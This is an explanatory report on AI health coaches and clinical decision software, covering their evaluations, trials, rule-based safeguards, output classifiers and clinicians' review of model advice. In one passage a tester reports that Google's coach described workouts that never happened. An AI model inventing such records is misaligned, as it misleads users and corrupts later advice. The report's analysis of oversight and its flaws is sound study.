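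The expanded version, Ask Coach, can write new code for calculations that the standard tools don't cover. It also stores facts from earlier conversations, such as "watches TV late at night", and discards them after a reasonable time. Safety for the users in the table above depends partly on the software keeping a record of a past eating disorder much longer than a record of a cold.

Code calculates an average reliably, but the model still chooses which average to calculate. "Am I getting fitter?" could refer to resting heart rate, daily steps or running speed. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, deal with this by having one agent write an analysis plan before any code. They check the plan against a 26-item list, which includes whether there is enough data to support a conclusion. A second agent interprets the results medically, a third coaches the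 user, and a fourth component decides which agents a question needs.

*VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model further from the data, letting it choose among 29 tools that analyse heart signals but never showing it the raw signals. A written persistence rule triggers an alert for atrial fibrillation after detections in three consecutive ten-second windows. This is much quicker to satisfy than Apple's rule, which takes at least an hour. A language model can then assess how urgent the alert is.

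A language model can write something false even when the calculations it draws on are correct. Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026) reports an early tester's complaint that Google's current coach described workouts that never happened. One tester's experience doesn't show how often this occurs, but a false workout could also make later advice wrong.

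### What Google's evaluation measured

Heydari and colleagues call their evaluation the most comprehensive of any health agent to date. It has ten tasks and used more than 7,000 human ratings and about 1,100 hours of work by experts and ordinary users. Two tasks test the agent's analysis plans and code. Four test its medical knowledge and reasoning, partly with 2,145 multiple-choice questions. In the other four, users and professional coaches rate conversations.

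To test the complete system, the researchers had 20 users and five health coaches rate its conversations about the records of 50 real people, five for each of ten common health profiles. These ratings show whether people liked the advice and found it competent. None of the ten tasks measured whether anyone slept better, lost weight or avoided an illness after following the advice. The system was a research project built on Gemini 2.0 models, and the researchers state that their work does not describe any Google product.

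Winslow and colleagues come closer to ordinary use, with more than 13,000 consenting users. They judge answers on safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation, but they also do not evaluate users' health. The staged release revealed problems that had not appeared in earlier testing, which is a good reason not to rely on ratings of prepared questions alone.

### Rules for when to stop coaching

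A coach also needs a way to recognise conversations that someone else should handle. In Bloom, five classifiers check each of Beebo's replies before the user sees it. They screen for risk of injury, body-image and eating problems, mental-health problems, motivation based on guilt, and advice outside the coach's competence. If any classifier flags a problem, the model rewrites the reply, and for the more serious problems the new version should refer the user to professional help.

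Ten outside researchers wrote 100 test exchanges, half of them meant to be harmful. After the team corrected some wrong labels, the classifiers caught 95% of the harmful replies. They did worst on mental health, where the published percentages imply two misses among 14 harmful replies. That is a small sample, but a miss could matter most in mental health. Each test exchange had only one question and one reply, so the results don't show whether the classifiers can detect a conversation that becomes medical gradually.

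Like OpenAI with ChatGPT Health, Google states limits on its Health Coach. It says the coach gives informational guidance, not medical advice, and isn't intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any condition or authorised to give professional recommendations about medicines. In its terms of service, Google also declines responsibility for the accuracy of the information. Yet Google advertises that the coach can summarise medical records, and someone who uploads a hospital letter will probably want to know what it means for them.

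Such statements may help settle who is liable, but they don't stop the model from giving a particular answer. The classifiers in Bloom can stop it at least some of the time.

### A trial of automated coaching without a language model

The strongest evidence for automated coaching comes from a product whose coaching did not depend on a language model. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 368 overweight American adults with prediabetes (blood glucose that is raised but below the threshold for diabetes). The researchers randomly referred participants to a year of either remote sessions with human coaches or using an app called Sweetch with a connected scale.

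To meet the main target, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, below 6.5%. They also had to achieve at least one of three things: lose 5% of their weight, lose 4% and exercise for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. The table adds results from *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, and from a follow-up study of the same participants reported in EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*:

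| | App | Human coaches |
|---|---|---|
| Started the programme | 171 of 183 (93.4%) | 153 of 185 (82.7%) |
| Completed it | 117 of 183 (63.9%) | 93 of 185 (50.3%) |
| Met the main target | 58 of 183 (31.7%) | 59 of 185 (31.9%) |
| Lost at least 5% of their weight | 31 of 183 (16.9%) | 37 of 185 (20.0%) |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 35 of 130 (26.9%) |
| Would have preferred the other programme | 46.5% | 31.5% |

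The researchers decided beforehand to count the app as no worse than human coaching if they could rule out a success rate more than 15 percentage points lower. That margin is generous when only 32% of the human-coached group succeeded, but the result made a deficit of more than about 8 points unlikely.

Timmerman Report points out that human coaching did slightly better among people who started their programme. Assuming that nobody who skipped their programme met the target, 39% of those who started with human coaches succeeded, compared with 34% of those who started with the app. However, people who wait several weeks for a human-led course and still turn up may be unusually determined. A health service deciding where to refer patients should care more about the original comparison, because patients can't benefit from a programme they don't start.

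The trial had no group without coaching, so it can't show how many people would have met the target anyway. An earlier trial, Alive-PD, suggests that some would. It tested a programme that used computer algorithms to set weekly goals. Over six months, HbA1c fell by an average of 0.26 points with the programme and 0.18 with usual care, according to *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care*. The fall was larger with the programme, but a fall of 0.2 in one person is weak evidence that coaching caused it.

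According to *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026), the AI in Sweetch chose which notifications to send using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to rewards and penalties. Participants most often rated weight tracking, activity tracking and the scale as helpful, so the adaptive notifications may not have contributed much. Sweetch didn't try to simulate conversation, which may be partly why its users were less satisfied than people with a human coach. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* nevertheless classifies the Sweetch trial as "conversational/adaptive AI", so readers could easily take it as evidence for chatbots.

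The trial also excluded people with diagnosed diabetes, severe heart conditions or psychiatric barriers to taking part, so its results provide little evidence about many of the users for whom ordinary advice is risky.

### Trials of language-model coaches

Jörke and colleagues tested whether adding a language model improves a coaching app. They randomly assigned 54 people to use either Bloom, which has a language model coach, or the same app without the coach and its generated messages, and tracked them for four weeks with Apple Watches. Across both groups combined, the number of people who exercised for at least 150 minutes a week doubled. Activity was not clearly higher with the language model. The study was too small and short to rule out a modest benefit, and the researchers did not intend it to settle the question.

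The trial did find differences in attitude. People with the coach enjoyed exercise more, were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal, and believed more strongly that their activity was good for them. Some said they had realised that gardening counts as physical activity (Stanford, 2026). The researchers hope these attitudes will keep people active for longer. That is plausible, but someone who feels more satisfied with the same amount of exercise might see less reason to do more. A longer trial would be needed to show which effect is larger.

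Both groups in the Bloom study became more active, so without a control group the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the chatbot. This is a reason for caution about *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, which reports better sleep and less severe insomnia after two weeks with a generative chatbot. Its participants were not randomly assigned, and only 44 of the 107 who agreed to take part kept to the programme. Many were waiting for the chatbot to start the conversation.

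*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* lists a more favourable result from a 2025 pilot randomised trial with 36 people. Those who engaged constantly with a generative chatbot were more active than the control group, although people who keep using a coach may be keener on exercise to begin with. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a review of AI chatbots more broadly, found no consistent benefit for sleep and little effect on weight.

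An automated programme can roughly match a human-led one for people with prediabetes, but nobody has yet shown convincingly that a language model makes such a programme better for physical health. In the near term, it may help more by making the programme more pleasant to use, which the people who used Sweetch seem to have wanted.

### From sleep to a drug dose

A user can lead a coach into medical territory without any one question seeming like a large step. Suppose the 72-year-old with heart failure uses a sleep coach on his watch during the week when he was retaining water:

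| He asks | What a good answer needs |
|---|---|
| "How did I sleep last week?" | A calculation from his watch's data |
| "Why do I keep waking up?" | General knowledge about sleep, and his habits |
| "I wake up short of breath. Is that my age?" | A clinical assessment, probably that day |
| "Could it be my water tablets?" | His prescriptions, and whether he is taking them |
| "I've gained 2 kg. Should I take an extra one?" | A prescriber, or a plan that one has already written |

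The first two questions are ordinary coaching. By the third, he needs a clinician, because waking up breathless can mean that heart failure is getting worse. A filter that blocks only requests about doses would act two questions too late. It would not act at all if he stopped after the third question, satisfied with an answer about getting older.

The design of a coach can encourage this drift. Motivational interviewing relies on open questions, and Ask Coach suggests up to three follow-up questions when its answer doesn't already contain one. The research agent that Heydari and colleagues built deliberately mixes wellness and clinical knowledge. While designing it, they collected real questions ranging from average hours of sleep to what might be wrong when someone has just vomited blood. They say that in practice such an agent should give context and connect people with clinical services.

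When Ask Coach lacks the data to answer a question, it explains why and steers the user towards something it can do. This is sensible if the user asked about a measurement his watch doesn't take. But if a man with heart failure says he is breathless, steering him back to his bedtime routine could delay his care. He needs the coach to tell him to phone his heart-failure nurse today. A clearly defined role may make refusals easier to accept. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that presenting Beebo as an exercise coach rather than a general assistant helped set users' expectations when it declined to give medical advice.

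Some software can answer the fifth question, as Medly does using a physician's thresholds. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* also lists a 2023 randomised trial of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust insulin. Those who used a conversational system reached their best dose in 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose clinicians adjusted it as usual. The trial was very small, and the review's description doesn't indicate that the system ran on a language model. A sleep coach that ends up answering the fifth question also lacks the dose limits and responsible prescriber that software built to adjust one drug can have. It probably has no information about his kidney function either, which a doctor would want to check before giving him more diuretic.

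## How is the division built into software?

A sleep coach can drift from bedtimes to drug doses because one language model handles the whole conversation, and nothing outside the model fixes where its part ends. Developers who want a firmer boundary connect the model to written rules. Most of their designs use one or more of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What settles the outcome | Typical failure |
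|---|---|---|
| A rule screens cases before the model | The rule, for cases it matches; the model, for the rest | An emergency in unexpected words reaches the model |
| The model extracts facts and a rule decides | The rule | A correct rule acts on a wrong fact |
| A rule checks the model's answer | The model, unless the check finds a fault | The check can't find what the answer leaves out |
| The model may raise urgency but never lower it | Whichever grade is higher | False alarms pile up |

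### Screening before the model

*MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal-health assistant that screens every message before its language model can reply. It uses written rules to check first for explicit signs of an emergency, then for clearly stated problems that need same-day care. If a rule matches, the software picks a prepared template and the model writes nothing.

Such rules match words, but people can describe bleeding in many ways, so the assistant has a second check for messages that match no rule. A small neural network turns the message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and code measures how similar that list is to the lists for some stored concerns. A similarity of 0.50 or more counts as an emergency, and one from 0.30 up to 0.50 counts as a same-day problem. Only messages below 0.30 go to the language model. This check should catch some paraphrases, but the developers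 have to test it to find out which messages the 0.30 threshold lets through.

A screening rule can also misdirect a case that it does recognise. *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes wound-care software that routes clinicians' questions by keyword. A question with a patient number goes to a model that reads that patient's notes. If there is no patient number, words such as "average" or "percentage" send the question to a route that runs calculations on the table of all patients. The software checks last for follow-up questions about a photograph. If a surgeon uploads a picture and asks "What percentage of this wound is dead tissue?", the software would therefore apparently send the question to the calculation route.

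That route also depends on a language model, which writes the code for each calculation. The code will do the arithmetic exactly, but it may use the wrong numbers.

### MedDEx: the model reads, the rule decides

Lu and colleagues give the model a narrower job in their system, MedDEx, which plans treatment in three stages:

1. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in fixed fields, such as the type of tumour, its mutations and whether surgeons have removed it. Most fields accept only listed values.
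2. Ordinary code works out anything that follows from those facts, then goes through the guideline branch by branch until it reaches a treatment scenario.
3. The model writes the plan, using only the part of the guideline for that scenario.

One of their cases was a patient whose 1.8 cm lung cancer had been surgically removed. One of two nearby lymph nodes contained cancer, and the tumour had a mutation in the EGFR gene. The code used these fields to calculate the cancer's stage and choose the scenario for treatment after surgery. The model then recommended at least three years of the drug osimertinib, as the patient's own clinician had. A rival system, in which several models discuss the case, did not choose a scenario and suggested chemotherapy or any drug of osimertinib's class. Another rival recorded the cancerous node as cancer-free but still recommended osimertinib.

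To find out whether code really follows a guideline better than a model does, Lu and colleagues gave both the same filled-in fields and the correct stage for lung-cancer patients. Each had to choose among nine scenarios. The table shows how often the choice matched the scenario implied by the treating clinician's plan, with each row for the model adding something to its instructions:

| Who chose, and with what | All cases | Cancer had not spread | Cancer had spread |
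|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with a list of scenarios | 38.3% | 69.4% | 4.9% |
| Model, with the guideline's entry rules added | 59.5% | 69.2% | 49.1% |
| Model, with step-by-step reasoning added | 58.3% | 64.2% | 52.1% |
| Model, with nine worked examples added | 35.4% | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Code | 79.9% | 73.5% | 86.8% |

The code was about 20 points ahead of the best-prompted model. Nearly all of the lead came from patients whose cancer had spread, for whom the guideline depends on mutations, earlier treatment and the number of tumours. For other patients, the code led by only about four points. With step-by-step reasoning, the model put patients in the right broad group of scenarios 94.2% of the time, the same rate as the code. It seems to have interpreted the cases well enough but mixed up closely related branches.

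Some of the remaining 20%, where the code's scenario differed from the reference, are not mistakes in the code. A keyword program inferred each reference scenario from the clinician's plan and may have misread some plans. Clinicians sometimes depart from a guideline for good reasons.

### What a rule does with bad inputs

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues left the rules alone and made their inputs steadily worse. This time the system had to work out the stage as well:

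| What the rules received | Matched the clinician's scenario |
|---|---|
| Fixed fields, with code calculating the stage | 67.0% |
| The same without the calculator | 65.3% |
| No separate step for collecting staging facts either | 54.5% |
| A free-text profile and a stage predicted by the model | 24.7% |

All four rows used the same deterministic rules. A hospital therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim that "a rules engine makes the final decision" unless it also knows how the facts get into the rules and how often those facts are wrong.

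The system can choose the right scenario even when some of the facts about a patient are wrong. In the full version, the exact stage was correct for only 26.9% of patients, but the scenario matched for 67.0%, because many stages lead to the same scenario. A slightly wrong tumour size often makes no difference, while a wrong answer about whether the cancer has spread sends the patient down a different branch. Developers should probably measure accuracy separately for each field and focus on the fields that decide a branch.

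The effect on the final written plans was smaller. Letting the model choose the scenario lowered agreement with clinicians' plans by 4.7 points. Giving it all nine parts of the guideline, instead of only the relevant one, lowered agreement by 15.7 points. Much of the rules' benefit may come from keeping irrelevant text away from the model.

Results also varied between benchmarks. On MEGA-CDP, which tests whether a system follows published decision trees to the right conclusion, MedDEx scored 96.3% with one model, compared with 83.7% for the best alternative. The code comes from the same trees that define the correct answers, so this mainly confirms that code executes a tree reliably. On MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions, MedDEx led by less than half a point, partly because several options could remain open after the rules had run. It made two model calls per case and took 1.1 seconds,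 while the discussing models, which scored about the same, made about 21 calls and took 152 seconds.

All the models in these tests had 7 to 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. The scores measure agreement with guidelines or with clinicians' plans, and nobody checked what happened to patients. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rules, but Lu and colleagues didn't test how well either model would follow the guideline unaided.

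### A test with a larger model

The closest thing to such a test is *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), which uses OpenAI's gpt-5.2 to automate the work of nurses who answer medical telephone lines. For each complaint, the nurse follows a guideline of yes-or-no questions. The questions run from those that would mean an ambulance to those that would mean care at home, and the first "yes" determines the advice.

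Their software starts from the note that a nurse writes during the call. The model picks one of 314 guidelines and answers all of its questions, and code then takes the most urgent "yes". They compared this with three simpler methods on 566 invented callers, using 14 levels of advice:

| Method | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
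| Model reads the guideline and decides | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Model answers the questions, code decides | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Here the guideline accounted for most of the improvement. Letting code make the decision added only about five percentage points, compared with 20 in the lung-cancer test. A larger model may need less help following a written procedure, but the two tasks are too different to be sure. Five points would still mean better advice for nearly 30 of the 566 callers.

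The test overstates how well the system performs. The company that owns the guidelines wrote the callers' cases, each to test a particular guideline question, and the developers are that company's software partner. On two sets of vignettes from other sources, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those vignettes gave too little detail to reach a decision without asking another question. In more than half of the errors in the first set, the software found no "yes" and gave no advice. In the second, most errors were definite but wrong advice, which is worse because nobody would know to check it.

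A deterministic rule doesn't make the whole system deterministic. Janiszewski and colleagues ran 50 cases ten times each and compared the results on a coarser, five-level scale. When code decided, the level changed between runs in three cases because the model answered the rule's questions differently. The level changed in six cases when the model decided using the guideline, and in ten when the model worked alone.

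### One wrong field

Suppose that in the programme monitoring the 72-year-old with heart failure, a model reads his notes and fills in the fields. One rule raises an alert if he gains more than 2 kg in three days. Another raises one if his oxygen saturation is below 94%, or below 88% if he has COPD. His file contains a letter from 2021 with the sentence "COPD excluded by breathing tests". The model misses the word "excluded" and records COPD.

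| Field | True value | Model's entry | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gain in three days | 2.0 kg | 2.0 kg | No alert, because 2.0 is not more than 2 |
| COPD | No | Yes | Lower the oxygen threshold from 94% to 88% |
| Oxygen saturation | 91% | 91% | No alert, because 91 is above 88 |

He gets no oxygen alert because the entry is wrong, even though both rules ran as intended. An auditor who reruns the rules on the stored fields will get the same result. If the software saves the field for later use, the mistake will keep suppressing the alert every day until someone corrects it. A model that reread the letter each morning might at least get the entry right on some days.

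A simpler rule, with a threshold of 94% for everyone, would have caught him. It would also have raised an alert almost daily for many people who do have COPD, so the programme wanted the extra fact.

As a precaution, the software could store the sentence from which the model took each fact, so that a nurse or a later check could compare "COPD: yes" with the original "COPD excluded". It could also require stronger evidence for facts that make an alert less likely than for facts that make one more likely. The model's output alone might be enough to record that he has missed his diuretic, since an error would at worst lead to an unnecessary phone call. "COPD: yes" should count only if the diagnosis is also in his problem list or a clinician has confirmed it.

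### Checking the answer afterwards

Rules can also check what the model has written. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built such checks into HAIMEDA, which drafts reports on damaged medical devices. HAIMEDA doesn't deal with patient care, but the problem of invented details is much the same.

HAIMEDA uses code to check exact facts and a neural network to check prose. The code compares dates, numbers and identifiers with the source. It accepts "03.11.2024" for "2024-11-03", but it would flag a serial number that ends in the letter O instead of a zero, which a reader could easily miss. The neural network estimates how close each statement is in meaning to the source material. The checks caught over 83% of invented exact facts and 72% of invented statements.

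A check of this kind compares the statements in an answer with the record, so it can't detect an omission. If the model's advice to the 72-year-old never mentions his breathlessness, there is no statement to compare. This gap is serious because omissions made up most of the severe errors in the *First, do NOHARM* benchmark. The remedy is a rule that requires certain content. HAIMEDA has such rules for its inputs. If the text contains a safety-critical term, the user must supply both a type of failure and a regulatory risk category. A clinical version could block any advice about weight gain in heart failure that doesn't say when to call for help.

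Quadri and colleagues search their model's text for keywords. For example, "pus" or "odor" indicates a high risk of infection, and "crepitus" (a crackling under the skin) indicates a critical one. If several keywords match, the system uses the highest risk. If the matching is as literal as their description suggests, "no pus and no odor" would count as high risk. A second check looks for banned phrases, such as unauthorised dosage instructions, and replaces the answer with a warning. They tried the system on representative tasks but don't report how often either check is wrong.

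### Raising urgency but never lowering it

Some developers have the language model and the rules each grade the case, in either order, and keep the higher grade. They accept some false alarms so that neither part can cancel the other's correct alert.

*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system that places patients in a queue at three levels of urgency. Certain terms in a patient's message can force the highest level, whatever grade the model gave. The database rejects any entry in which this layer of rules has lowered a grade, so a programming mistake elsewhere can't cause the rules to downgrade a patient. Patients at all three levels get the same form of message, which always ends with instructions for seeking more urgent help and never includes advice that they can wait.

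The list of terms is empty, however, so the layer currently does nothing. No clinician has approved a list, and the developers considered an unapproved one to be a new untested claim rather than a safeguard. This shows that the software for a safety rule can be complete before anyone has settled its medical content.

The opposite danger is a system that escalates everything. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of triage in Nigerian primary care, includes a hypothetical model that gives every patient the highest grade, and so has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. A system that keeps the higher of two grades can only move towards that extreme as components are added, because each one can add alerts but not remove them.

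### Combining the thresholds with Sentinel

Kim and colleagues published results for their agent, Sentinel, and for a set of fixed thresholds, which can be used to estimate roughly what combining the two would do. Clinicians thought that 104 of the 467 readings needed action within 24 hours and that the other 363 did not.

| | Cases caught, of 104 | Sensitivity | False alarms, of 363 | Specificity |
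|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds alone | 102 | 98.1% | 148 | 59.2% |
| Agent alone | 92 | 88.5% | 52 | 85.7% |
| Either may raise an alert | 102–104 | 98.1–100% | 148–200 | 44.9–59.2% |
| Both must agree | 90–92 | 86.5–88.5% | 0–52 | 85.7–100% |

The combinations have ranges because the published totals give how many readings each system flagged, but not which ones. The thresholds missed two cases and the agent missed 12. If the agent also missed the thresholds' two, letting either system raise an alert misses two cases, and requiring both to agree misses 12. If the agent caught those two, letting either raise an alert misses none, and requiring both misses 14. The overlap in false alarms is also unknown, so anywhere from none to all of the agent's 52 may be among the thresholds' 148.

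Both systems start from the same reading, so both are likely to miss a patient whose numbers look harmless. Multiplying their error rates gives a sensitivity of 99.8% if either system may raise an alert, but that figure is probably too high because it assumes that the two make mistakes independently.

Letting the agent add alerts to those the thresholds raise could catch at most two more cases and might cause up to 52 more false alarms. The possible gain is small because thresholds this sensitive miss very few cases. A clinic with stricter thresholds, which miss more, would benefit more from a model that can only add alerts.

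Requiring agreement looks better when compared with using the agent alone. It would miss at most two more cases and might remove some false alarms. It would also cost $85 instead of $159, because the agent would need to examine only the 250 readings that the thresholds had flagged, at $0.34 each. Kim and colleagues cite a similar sepsis system, COMPOSER-LLM, in which a language model looks for context only when a predictive model is uncertain, and they report that this can reduce false alarms substantially. But requiring agreement lets the agent cancel alerts, so it would miss 10 to 12 more cases than the thresholds alone.

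A third possibility is to send a reading to a nurse whenever the thresholds and the agent disagree. On these figures, they disagreed about between 106 and 214 readings, or 23% to 46% of the total, so the nurses' workload could be manageable or overwhelming. All of this also assumes that the agent would grade readings as it did in the study. It might well grade them differently if it could see that a threshold had already raised an alert.

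### When a fact is missing

Every rule needs some instruction for an empty field, and developers choose very different ones:

| System | What a missing fact becomes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Janiszewski and colleagues | "No" | A symptom nobody asked about looks like one the caller denied |
| Quadri and colleagues | Zero, for numbers | A wound that nobody measured looks healed |
| Lu and colleagues | "Unknown" for some fields, a default for others | A default can choose a branch of the guideline |
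| *KinyaMed* | Extra priority, if the model can't classify the case | The queue fills up if this happens often |

Replacing missing numbers with zero is the most worrying of these. Quadri and colleagues do it so that their dashboard works with incomplete records. Their software also inserts the measurements from the patient's latest visit into the model's instructions and tells the model to prioritize them over anything else it retrieves. If a nurse didn't measure the wound at that visit, the model could receive a wound area of zero as fact.

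Treating missing information as "no" is reasonable when a trained nurse has written a full note, but not when a patient has typed one sentence. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version with an explicit "unknown", which would lead to another question or to a nurse. *KinyaMed* ranks cases that the model can't classify, or classifies with too little confidence, below the critical ones but above those it has graded urgent. Similarly, in home monitoring, a missing morning weight would be a reason to phone the 72-year-old. If the software reused yesterday's weight instead, it would show no gain even if he were still gaining.

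### Logs and versions

Splitting the work into steps makes mistakes easier to trace if the software records each step. Lu and colleagues can trace a bad plan to the extracted facts, the calculated stage, the chosen scenario or the final text. Janiszewski and colleagues keep the guideline and every answered question, so a reviewer can see which "yes" produced the advice. For the 72-year-old, an auditor with such a log would find "COPD: yes" within minutes. If a single model had given only a grade and a paragraph of reasons, the auditor would have to guess whether it had misread the letter or underestimated the reading.

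A useful log needs the original reading, the extracted facts with their sources, the branch that the rules took, and the final output. It also needs the version of everything involved, including the model, rules, prompt and field definitions, because a change to any of them can alter a decision. *KinyaMed* stores the model's decision thresholds and other settings with the model, and the service won't start if it can't apply them exactly. Staff will notice an outage, but a model running with the wrong thresholds could misgrade patients unnoticed for months.

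Fixed fields also make it easier to replace the model. A company can run the old and new versions on the same stored records and list every field that differs. If the new model changes "COPD: yes" to "COPD: no" for 40 patients, someone can check those 40 records. Comparing two sets of free-text assessments would take much longer.

### Who writes the rules

Guidelines keep changing, so somebody has to keep the rules up to date. Janiszewski and colleagues avoid this work by using guidelines that a company already maintains for telephone nurses. But these guidelines are proprietary, so outsiders can't read the rules that determine what advice a patient gets.

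Language models can now do much of the drafting of rules. Two coding assistants wrote the first version of the code for MedDEx's rules. Lu and colleagues checked the code against the guidelines, ran it on examples, reviewed it themselves and froze it before the evaluation. They acknowledge that these checks do not replace independent clinical validation.

When there is no guideline to transcribe, a model can propose rules and code can test them on patients' data. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) had GPT-5 suggest yes-or-no rules for predicting outcomes such as death or a long hospital stay. GPT-5 was given summary statistics but no individual records. Code discarded rules that predicted poorly or duplicated others, a second model removed those that made no medical sense, and a third combined the remaining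 rules into a short checklist, with one point for each item.

Across eight prediction tasks, the checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method whose results are harder to apply at the bedside, reached 0.72. When a model wrote checklists without the testing, the average fell to 0.59. The model's medical knowledge evidently helped it suggest rules but was a poor guide to which ones worked.

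People can inspect the result, which is the main attraction. One checklist predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis:

- Lung function has fallen by at least 15% from its best in five years.
- Lung function is 50% of the expected value or less.
- Lung function is 30% of the expected value or less.
- The patient has needed intravenous antibiotics for at least 15 days in hospital or 20 days at home.

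Two points mean high risk. Anyone at 30% or below scores on both the second and third items, and so is rated high risk whatever the other answers are. That may be sensible, but a clinician can easily spot it and object if it isn't, which would be much harder with a neural network.

The choice of threshold is less visible. The software picks the number of points that gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which also determines how much a missed case counts relative to a false alarm. If half of the patients will have the event, the two errors count the same. If only 2% will, there are 49 people without the event for each person with it, so one missed case counts as much as 49 false alarms. The logic of the treatment threshold implies that this weight should depend on how much harm each error does, which the formula leaves out. Whoever approves such a checklist ought to approve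 the threshold separately.

Clinicians can approve a checklist without judging whether its rules are right. Eighteen clinicians compared four of these checklists with scores produced by another method, and in 81% of comparisons they preferred to use the checklist. But Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues had told them to assume that both predicted equally well, so they were judging which was easier to use.

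Rules also need revision when hospitals change what they record. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), Xu, Yang and colleagues have a language model write a prediction program in ordinary code and improve it through small edits, guided by the program's errors. The software keeps every valid version. When a measurement disappears or a new one is added, the model revises the last validated program instead of starting over, so a reviewer can compare the old and new rules line by line. They tested this updating only on simulated changes.

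When a model can redraft a rule in minutes, the bottleneck moves from drafting to approval, because each new version needs a clinician with the time and authority to approve it. The list in *KinyaMed* is empty because the project has the software but no such clinician.

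## Do clinicians catch the errors, and when can their review be removed?

Many of the designs and laws described so far depend on a clinician, who must approve an output before it takes effect. This protects patients only if the clinician would notice a mistake, and few of these designs and laws come with any figure for how many bad outputs the clinician stops. That figure matters most when a company wants to reduce the review, as one hopes to do in Utah.

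### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to think about the case, information that didn't come from the software, and the authority to overrule it. Mistakes also have to be frequent enough to hold the reviewer's attention.

Review time is the easiest of these to check. The clinicians in the Sentinel study typically spent less than half a minute on each home reading. A clinician who approves a recommendation that quickly may well be right, but hasn't gone back through the patient's chart.

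More time doesn't help clinicians catch an error if the information they need is missing. Suppose a model summarises the record of the 72-year-old with heart failure and leaves out a recent blood test showing that his kidneys are failing. A physician who sees only the summary can judge whether the recommendation follows from it, but she can't discover the missing test.

Reviewers nearly always have formal authority to overrule software, but whether they can use it in practice depends on how hard it is to disagree. For example, accepting a recommendation may take one click while refusing it takes a written explanation. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned Utah's regulators that professionals often face pressure to approve a machine's recommendations quickly, until supervision becomes a formality.

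Reviewers find it hard to stay alert for rare mistakes. If software errs once in 200 cases and a physician reviews 40 cases a day, she sees about one error in a five-day week. Better software can therefore make each remaining error harder to catch, though patients may still be safer overall. For example, if the error rate drops from 5% to 0.5% while the share of errors that reviewers catch drops from 80% to 40%, uncaught errors fall from 1% of cases to 0.3%.

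Automation bias can have a greater effect when these conditions are poor. Researchers usually measure it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

### Physicians given flawed advice

In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in a language model's recommendations. Their randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 physicians, all trained in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group was given sound recommendations for every case, while the other was given recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six.

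The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

Physicians in this trial did worse with bad advice than with good advice, even though errors were common, they knew that language models make them, and they were free to ignore the advice. But the trial was small and used written vignettes, so the physicians had no patient to question. It also had no comparison without advice, so it shows how much harm bad advice can do, but not whether the physicians would have been better off without the model.

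### Letting the model check the clinician

Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, reversed the roles by having a language model check its clinicians' work. As clinicians see patients and write their notes, AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reviews the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible safety problem that the clinician should look at before continuing, though the clinician still makes every decision.

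*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Physicians who rated a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The human reviewer works under better conditions in this arrangement than in the Pakistani trial. A clinician who has examined a child has information that the model lacks, and has usually formed an opinion before the signal appears. The study provides weaker evidence on whether patients benefited. The raters worked from the notes, and the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards showed no clear difference. An independent trial that measured patients' health would be needed to settle whether they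 benefited.

Google's research system g-AMIE, described in 2025 in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, takes the patient's history by text but may not give individual medical advice. It sends a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a draft plan to a supervising physician, who can edit them and decides what to tell the patient. In 60 scenarios played by actors, g-AMIE took better histories and drafted better plans than clinicians working under the same restriction. Supervising it took less time than a full consultation.

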